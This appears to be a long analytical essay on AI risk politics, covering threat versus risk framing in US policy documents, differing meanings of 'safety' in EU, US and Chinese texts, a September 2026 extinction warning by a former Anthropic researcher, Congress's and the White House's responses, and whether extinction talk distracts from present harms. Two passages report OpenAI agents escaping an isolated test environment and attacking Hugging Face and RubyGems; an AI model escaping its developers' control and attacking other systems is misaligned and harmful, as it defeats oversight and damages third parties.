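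They looked for two patterns, based on Corry's distinction between threats and risks. Writers using threat language name an adversary, stress urgency and call for exceptional measures, while those using risk language propose regulation or monitoring. The patterns appeared in how often codes occurred together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only seven times and with "adversary" once. The separation was incomplete, though, since "militarization" appeared with "risk" more often (27 times) than with "threat" (11).

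The clearest contrast was between a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, and Biden's 2023 executive order. The figures are each code's share of all codings in that document.

| Document | Militarization | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI (2019) | 10.67% | 3.34% |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | 1.60% | 20.32% |

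The commission's report used "militarization" about three times as often as "regulation" and referred to China 696 times, while the order used "regulation" almost 13 times as often as "militarization". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to the two institutions' different jobs. Most of the threat language came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's term, but they left open whether the president mattered, partly because Trump signed an order in 2020 that mostly used risk language.

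Texts from scientists more often concerned humanity as a whole, but they did not all describe the danger in the same way. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and called for research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify these as risk language, but they classify the extinction statement as threat language because it invokes extinction and compares AI to nuclear war. The second classification is debatable, since the statement refers to mitigating a risk and names neither an enemy nor an exceptional measure. They place *Situational Awareness* in the national threat category and note that Aschenbrenner's investment firm may have influenced his views.

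### How far 25 texts can be trusted

The researchers searched government websites for documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Their sample can show how officials write about AI when security is already the subject, but not how often they treat AI as a security matter. This is a bigger limitation than the small number of texts, because a larger sample chosen the same way would have the same problem. Schiff instead began with the government's own list of AI documents, and geopolitics was the main theme in only four of the 63. Even in the researchers' sample, a 2024 State Department statement contained none of the threat or risk language they were looking for.

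The press sample was also narrow. It came from CNN and the *New York Times*, so it says little about conservative or specialist outlets.

The codes also mix a text's attitude with its subject matter. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of the codings in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, about four times the commission's share. But that report was an overview of AI and national security for members of Congress, so it had to describe military uses whether or not its author considered China a danger. The main comparison has a similar weakness, because the commission was advising on defence in 2019 and the White House was instructing civilian agencies in 2023. The difference in percentages could come from the institution, the president, the year or the type of document, and two texts are too few to separate these explanations.

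A policy can also invoke strong powers in mild language. The 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their largest models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still regard such reports as ordinary politics, because governments require similar information from drug companies and aircraft makers. Their view is reasonable, but it implies that neither a policy's wording nor its legal basis is enough to identify an extraordinary measure.

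### What "safety" means in Europe, America and China

Governments can also use the same word for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, all from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window 15 words wide through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. For each pair of terms they calculated a score:

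score = ln[p(a,b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −ln p(a,b)

Here p(a) is the share of windows containing term a, p(b) is the share containing term b, and p(a,b) is the share containing both. The score is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together. If "safety" and "health" each occur in 10% of windows, we would expect both in 1% of windows by chance. If both actually occur in 5%, the score is 0.54.

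| Texts | Term with the most links to others | Terms closest to "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk | Health (0.52), security (0.32), trustworthy AI (0.27) |
| United States | Risk | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34), risk mitigation (0.23) |
| China | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China regulate different things under the same name. In their reading, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, like a machine or a medical device. The United States treats it as a system that engineers can make perform better, and leaves its use in schools, workplaces and banks to different agencies. China treats it as part of the infrastructure of a stable society, and its rules focus on labelling and controlling AI-generated content.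 Negotiators could therefore all endorse "AI safety" while holding incompatible plans.

The European result has the best support, since "safety" and "health" appear together in 715 windows. The American result is much weaker because "robustness" and "reliability" each seem to have occurred only once in the processed US texts. Each word is counted in 15 windows, which is the number a single occurrence produces as the window moves forward one word at a time. Translation complicates the Chinese comparison because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which the researchers counted separately in English. Some of the term's prominence therefore comes from the language rather than policy.

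Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, but their own evidence on Europe suggests otherwise. Certification, technical documents and independent inspection are typical of risk-based framing, and the EU adopted its AI Act through the normal legislative process.

### Security as a reason to build

In China, the language of security has also served to promote AI. Jinghan Zeng, in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), argues that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Unlike in the usual picture of securitization, the danger is having too little of the technology, and the audience is largely people who can help build it. Zeng links the approach to China's historical anxiety about technological weakness, the Communist Party's concern for its own survival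 and rivalry with the United States. He also warns that it could undermine some of China's own aims for AI. Guo and Zhang's results show the same vocabulary being used to support tighter control, in rules that make companies test and register their systems.

American officials have made similar appeals to security. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called it a "national security imperative" for the United States to achieve and keep global technological dominance. The plan also addressed dangers from the technology itself, telling officials to test whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But its overall argument was that the country had to stay ahead, which was closer to Aschenbrenner's position than to the extinction statement's. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards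 and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for security flaws in foreign AI systems.

Britain also changed its vocabulary, but with less emphasis on a rival. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Although the new name suggests national defence, the institute continued to study how people might lose control of AI, a concern for humanity carried over from the Bletchley summit.

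The comparison with the atomic bomb also appears in official documents. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match humans at most tasks. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI, calling it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Aschenbrenner had used the same analogy in June 2024, but it is an obvious one, so its use here does not show that he inspired these documents. The Genesis Mission also falls far short of what he predicted, since it gives scientists an AI platform built on federal data and supercomputers but leaves the race to superintelligence to private companies.

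## Why an extinction warning reached Congress in September 2026 when earlier ones had not

The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement, but its main result was a few lines in leaders' speeches. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could soon kill everyone. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action.

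Some members of Congress had already heard the warning that AI might cause human extinction. In 2023, Senator Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's statement about humanity's survival, and in April 2026, Representative Crane asked whether the AI race might end in humanity's destruction. In September, many more members spoke about the risk, and several of them made proposals. By early December, Congress had not passed any of these proposals.

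### What Coxon said and who agreed

Coxon had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

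Coxon was describing what other people believed, so they could confirm or deny it, and several confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put his own estimate of the probability above 10% over the next ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His colleague Samuel Marks said more senior employees were generally more worried.

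Some of the support came from outside Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined OpenAI's board that week. He wrote that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control and that most people could die.

These statements are good evidence that well-placed researchers hold the belief, but weaker evidence that it is true. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction the way an insurer measures the chance of a fire. As Axios explains, a researcher who says 10% may be expressing little more than great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most people, however, hear the figure as they would a 10% chance that the plane they were about to board would crash.

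### A hundred times the views

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), in *Fortune*, compared Coxon's post with posts about two earlier resignations. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's, when he left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's, when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. The counts cover different periods, and a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, but neither problem could explain why Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's.

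Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was new, but the difference in wording probably mattered. Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" was about how a company is run. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", but did not say in that sentence what the danger was. Coxon said who would die and by when, in terms anyone could understand without knowing the industry.

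Plain wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Geoffrey Hinton also spoke plainly after leaving Google in May 2023, and he was far better known. Sharma's case is the most useful comparison because he worked for the same company and gave a similar warning only seven months earlier, so the explanation may lie in what changed in between.

### Confirmation from inside the companies

Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly while they still worked at Anthropic. The company was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, so a senior employee who said it had no plan for controlling its future products was taking a risk. According to Axios, the story became much bigger when Hubinger backed Coxon.

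But insiders had confirmed the danger before. The company heads did so in 2023, and in July 2026 an open letter called on the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at leading AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. The letter had many more signatories than Coxon had public supporters, and some were more senior, yet it drew a smaller response. "Pacing" is an abstract demand, and the letter did not come with a resignation. Insider support may be necessary for a warning like Coxon's to succeed, but it was clearly not enough.

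### The summer's incidents

Also in July, OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Researchers had warned for years that AI might escape its developers' control and hack other computers, and now it had done so to a company that many people in the industry used every day.

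The attack was a focusing event in Kingdon's sense, but it did not open a policy window by itself. Before Coxon's post, a commentary in the Independent Tribune called Washington's response "muted" and noted that Congress had not called any major hearings. Birkland's finding about clear causes and harms may explain this, since outsiders could not easily say what had gone wrong or who had suffered. Coxon's post gave the attack a meaning, because an AI that escapes a test looks far more serious to someone who has just read that its makers fear for everyone's life.

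Members of Congress connected the two. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that safety researchers were resigning and powerful models were breaking out of their laboratories while companies raced ahead. The same week, Anthropic said it had stopped several efforts by scientists whose research could have produced biological weapons, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

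The incidents fit the content of the warning better than anything else that changed between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. They were recent, documented cases of loss of control. Coxon's post might still have spread without them, and no comparison can rule that out.

### Data centres and groups that were ready

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, also grew during these months. Lichtenberg cites polls and other tracking showing that opinion was turning against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Over the summer, two governors who had welcomed the industry, Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict new projects.

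People angry about their electricity bills do not necessarily fear extinction, so the opposition probably mattered because it made criticism of AI companies safe for politicians in both parties. It also affected legislation independently of Coxon. The one AI-related bill that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to a vote the following week dealt narrowly with data centres.

Advocacy groups, some of which had spent years and large sums on warning the public, were ready to act. Eight days after Coxon's post, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers (ARI 2026). The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of state laws. Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed the letter alongside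 the Future of Life Institute. These groups fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs. But they had been just as active in February, so their work better explains why remedies were available in September than why the warning reached Congress then.

### Could repetition alone explain it?

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. When someone voices a belief in public, other people find it easier to call to mind, so they judge it more plausible and repeat it, which makes it more familiar still. The belief can spread this way whether or not it is true, and without anyone learning anything new.

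An information cascade works similarly, but through deliberate reasoning. Suppose two senators say they take an extinction warning seriously. A third has doubts, but reasons that two people's judgement is worth more than one person's, and says the same. A fourth hears three senators agree, although the third added no information. Small accidents early on, such as which popular account shares a post first, can therefore determine whether millions of people see the post.

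The idea of a cascade fits the size of the reaction rather well. Coxon's post contained a striking claim about researchers' beliefs but no new experiment, and it spread far more widely than the July letter. The idea fits the researchers less well, because people like Hubinger and Christiano had their own professional knowledge and did not need to copy anyone. It is also hard to disprove afterwards, since any belief that spreads quickly will look like a cascade.

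Three months later, members of Congress were publishing more detailed bills. If repetition had been the only cause, attention would probably have faded once news coverage moved to other topics. The most plausible account is that the incidents and the anger about data centres had prepared an audience, Coxon and his colleagues gave it a simple claim from a credible source, and a cascade then multiplied the attention. On this account, the number of views is weak evidence of how serious the danger is, and 100 million views do not make Coxon a better authority than Hinton.

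### Attention in September, but no vote

In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members calling for action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

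Many of the remedies they discussed predated the warning. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems so that a person could shut them down. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) had described a bill that would set up federal oversight of the most advanced models. LawAI, a legal research group, called another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, the best attempt so far at a federal framework for such models, but opposed passing it as written. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

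New proposals followed quickly. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill on 16 September. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a temporary select committee to study AI across the usual committee boundaries. Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders, who had not decided by 11 September. Some members disliked the idea because it might take work from their own committees.

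The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Soon after Coxon's post, they announced that they would seek to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Their bill, unveiled on 23 September, would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

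Sanders had also wanted to halt much of the industry for other reasons. Months earlier, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed stopping the growth of data centres until Congress agreed on rules for AI, so much of the remedy predated the warning, as Kingdon would expect. The conservative magazine City Journal attacked the plan as an assault on growth.

None of these proposals came to a vote that month, so a warning of human extinction from inside the industry was apparently not yet enough to make Congress act. After 11 September the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election, and Republican leaders showed no urgency. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays what senators told the Associated Press. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the work Congress had not finished, including a budget,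 and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down, and Altman agreed the same day, so the companies were not an obstacle in public. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Kingdon's later followers would say that the agenda window, when an issue can get lawmakers' attention, had opened, but that the decision window, when a policy can be adopted, had not.

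### Those who rejected the warning

President Trump said on 10 September that he was not concerned about AI leading to human extinction but was worried about losing the AI race, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a Chinese news report. His view matters more than most because a president can veto a law and can also act without one.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could reduce the dangers. Michael was not a neutral judge of a warning from Anthropic, because the Pentagon was in court with the company over limits on the military use of its models. He said the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere.

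Other critics saw a commercial motive. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic's stock market listing wait until Coxon's claims had been investigated. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), an investigation in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, tied groups that issue such warnings to the company's supporters. Many people online took Hubinger's post for marketing, reasoning that saying a product could kill everyone makes it sound very powerful.

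The theory fits Coxon poorly, since he gave up his shares and called his former employer reckless. A more reasonable question is who would gain from the remedies. Amodei suggested letting the largest AI companies coordinate their pace, which could also protect them from competition. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) made this criticism from the left in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in *The American Prospect*. They called the reaction "mass panic" and argued that the companies' heavy spending might be the real reason they wanted to slow down. They also asked why the government did not simply use existing laws.

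Existing laws would work for some of the harms. Breaking into another company's computers has been a federal crime since the 1980s. But the hacking law covers people who gain access intentionally, and it is unclear whom to charge when software breaks in against its developer's wishes. Existing laws also mostly apply after the damage is done, so they would not help against extinction.

Some Democrats in Congress were unconvinced too. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually lost credibility. But the same member supported a select committee on AI, so that their staff would not have to learn the subject. A politician's support for a proposal is therefore poor evidence that they accept the threat behind it.

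Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who testified with Altman in 2023, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill every human. He was objecting to the substance of Coxon's claim, which few of the others did.

In securitization theory, the warning was a securitizing move that divided its audience. Many legislators repeated the language of survival, but the president rejected it, and the Sanders–Casar ban, the measure that most clearly depended on that language, did not win enough support to pass. By the Copenhagen School's standard, the move had not succeeded by December.

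### The White House acts without Congress

On 29 September the administration announced an executive order and an agreement with the industry. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" and ushering in "super intelligence". The government was using the term as a promise three weeks after Coxon had used it for something that might kill everyone.

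Trump then created a four-member Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton to coordinate federal work on AI (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). By early December the force had told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year, a more definite step than any Congress had taken. Coxon's warning may have hastened this instruction, but Trump had dismissed the fear of extinction, and a House measure discussed that summer already included outside audits. The attacks by OpenAI's agents would have been enough reason for the instruction even without the warning.

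### The election and the December bills

In an NBC exit poll from the 3 November election, cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups favouring safety rules or hostile to the big AI companies. These figures confirm that AI had become an election issue, but they don't measure how much of the concern was about extinction, because the exit poll combined AI with data centres and the ballot measures were about data centres.

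Meanwhile, the AI companies had been lobbying harder. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that spending rose sharply in the third quarter. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would close the policy window. The fear is reasonable because legislators seldom pass a second law on a subject soon after the first.

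Three more ambitious bills were on the table by 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe what they share. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would control:

- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check the models.
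- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. The government could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, which might let it ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the danger Coxon described, a race towards AI that improves itself. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

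| Proposal | Main sponsors | Date | Status in early December | Older than the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House kill-switch bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced by 11 September | Not passed | Almost certainly |
| Senate kill-switch bill | Kennedy (R) | Planned for 16 September | Not passed | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced by 15 September | Not passed | Probably |
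| Select committee on AI | Gallego (D), Lieu (D) | Proposed by 11 September | No decision announced | Lieu's private proposal may be |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | 23 September | Not passed | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D), with Jay Obernolte (R) on the original only | Original by 27 July, later revised | Not passed | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Week of 30 November | Introduced | No |
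| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Week of 30 November | Discussion draft | No |

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced, so the December bills are mainly bids to set the terms for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Coxon's warning probably affected how much these bills demand more than whether they exist. Hashim and colleagues say that vague statements turned into detailed text because of events in the previous few months, but those events included an election and further revelations about the companies as well as the warning.

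### Will the parties divide over AI?

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how AI became a partisan subject in US state legislatures in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They surveyed 129 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced four state AI laws from 2019 to 2022 through hearings and votes. They identified four possible triggers of a partisan split: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which established policy area the issue joins.

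Legislators agreed most when the problem was new and general. In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. An Idaho bill covered software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. It met resistance because it required proof that the software was free of racial bias. Its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept the one for transparency, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado, a bill against discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with insurers and civil rights groups on opposite sides.

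Human extinction is a very new and general political issue, and neither party has traditionally made it a cause. From the study, one would therefore expect Cruz and Sanders to sound equally alarmed, as they did in September. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, described a conference that featured both Sanders and Steve Bannon, a far-right media host (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Jacobson and colleagues warn that such agreement can be a "pseudo-consensus" that lasts only until someone proposes a strong remedy.

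The autumn's bills only partly support that warning. Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-led the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised version by 4 December, although he and Trahan were still talking. The MONITOR Act, with its licensing system, had no Republican sponsor. But the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor. One sponsor is limited evidence, but it suggests that strict regulation on this subject does not automatically drive Republicans away.

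Who takes part may matter more. Republican legislators in the survey gave private companies' views much more weight than Democrats did, so the companies' requests for regulation should have made it easier for Republicans to support it. But the warning came from Anthropic, which was in open conflict with a Republican administration, so Republicans had a reason to distrust it. Democrats have also begun to claim the issue as their own. Representative Joe Morelle of New York called it a top priority for the next Congress and said Republicans should be ashamed for doing nothing.

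The study covers only state bills that passed before ChatGPT's release, so it is a limited guide to Congress in 2027. Moran, who wants a kill switch but also says "we need AI to flourish", has since argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards if they hope to win in 2028. Trahan has told Democrats they cannot wait until then.

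## Does talk of extinction crowd out other AI harms?

According to the distraction argument, talk of human extinction takes time and concern away from problems with how AI is used now. Employers already use software that can discriminate against job applicants, companies use AI to replace or monitor workers, and police use it for surveillance. Many critics of extinction warnings object more to this distraction than to the prediction itself.

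The argument that talk of extinction crowds out other AI harms combines three claims. The first is that the public worries less about present harms after hearing about extinction. The second is that legislators spend time on extinction that they would otherwise spend on discrimination, labour and surveillance. The third is that the warnings give AI companies influence by making their products look powerful and their executives indispensable. Experiments contradict the first claim, at least in the short term. The other two remain largely untested, although counts of bills and documents show that extinction took up little space in US legislation before September 2026.

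### The charge

The argument has a plausible start, since the policy agenda is short and a new issue can push out an old one.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, makes the charge most sharply. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when US cigarette executives met and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, instead volunteer that their products might wipe out civilisation, whereas even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents.

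In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In Kayser-Bril's account, talk of future catastrophe made those problems seem small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built. That September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement to the European Parliament and within seconds praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Politicians and journalists probably also found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

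*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. It found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues argue that the catastrophe narrative is already creating "political lock-in effects". Their examples include von der Leyen's speech, the choice of Yoshua Bengio to help lead work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. Because the review covers only academic papers, it can show what researchers assume but not that regulators did less about present harms.

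Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, attacks the premise of most extinction warnings. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match humans at most tasks. In the article's subtitle, Mueller calls it an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". AI progress in 2026 has made it harder to call AGI an illusion, but the distraction argument does not depend on AGI being one, since a real danger can also take attention away from other dangers.

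### Five headlines about the end of humanity

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best test of the claim about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

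Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

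People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could have been chance. If the distraction argument were right, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

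The only sign of distraction in the data came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. It was probably a fluke, since the larger third experiment found no such drop.

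The experiments have two limits. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public in September 2026 heard about extinction for weeks. The rating scales also let participants score every danger highly, while legislators have limited time and must choose which dangers to address. Hoes was cautious about the finding in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals, but says they leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

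### Jobs and children move people more

A survey experiment from October 2025 suggests that most people find extinction the least compelling subject, which is another reason to doubt that it displaces other worries in the public's mind. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

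Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four of the messages, picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message about three times. This method prevents people from calling everything important, a problem the rating scales in the earlier experiments had.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so respondents were not put off by every large-scale danger.

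Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers also note that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports about Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

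The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they acted afterwards. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of political action, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The test also used only three messages per theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and something similar could have happened to existential risk.

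Several of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand protection from AI's dangers, including the catastrophic ones. They propose building that demand by appealing to people's concerns about jobs and children. Once enough voters care about AI for these everyday reasons, they argue, politicians will have to adopt measures that also reduce the larger risks. Under this plan, concern about present harms would help put extinction on the agenda.

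### The case for saying "extinction" anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that plan will backfire. On the book's website, Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against hiding a fear of extinction behind more familiar worries:

- People notice when someone is arguing for something other than what they believe, and stop trusting them.
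- Hiding the fear is probably unnecessary, since officials respond better to direct talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes.
- A rule that solves a smaller problem will not stop companies from building superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones.

Soares bases the second reason on his conversations with elected officials since mid-2023. At one dinner, guests brought up terrorists who might use AI, and an official replied that he was much more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. Such stories show that some officials are receptive, but they are little evidence about the rest, since an official who agrees to dine with people worried about AI is unlikely to be typical. Soares also admits that he and Yudkowsky have no expertise in politics.

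The third reason is the most persuasive, because voters alarmed about chatbots and children will probably get a law on that subject. It applies less to broader measures, such as outside audits, which could uncover both kinds of danger. The first reason does not count against everyone who campaigns on jobs, since many people sincerely worry about both jobs and extinction.

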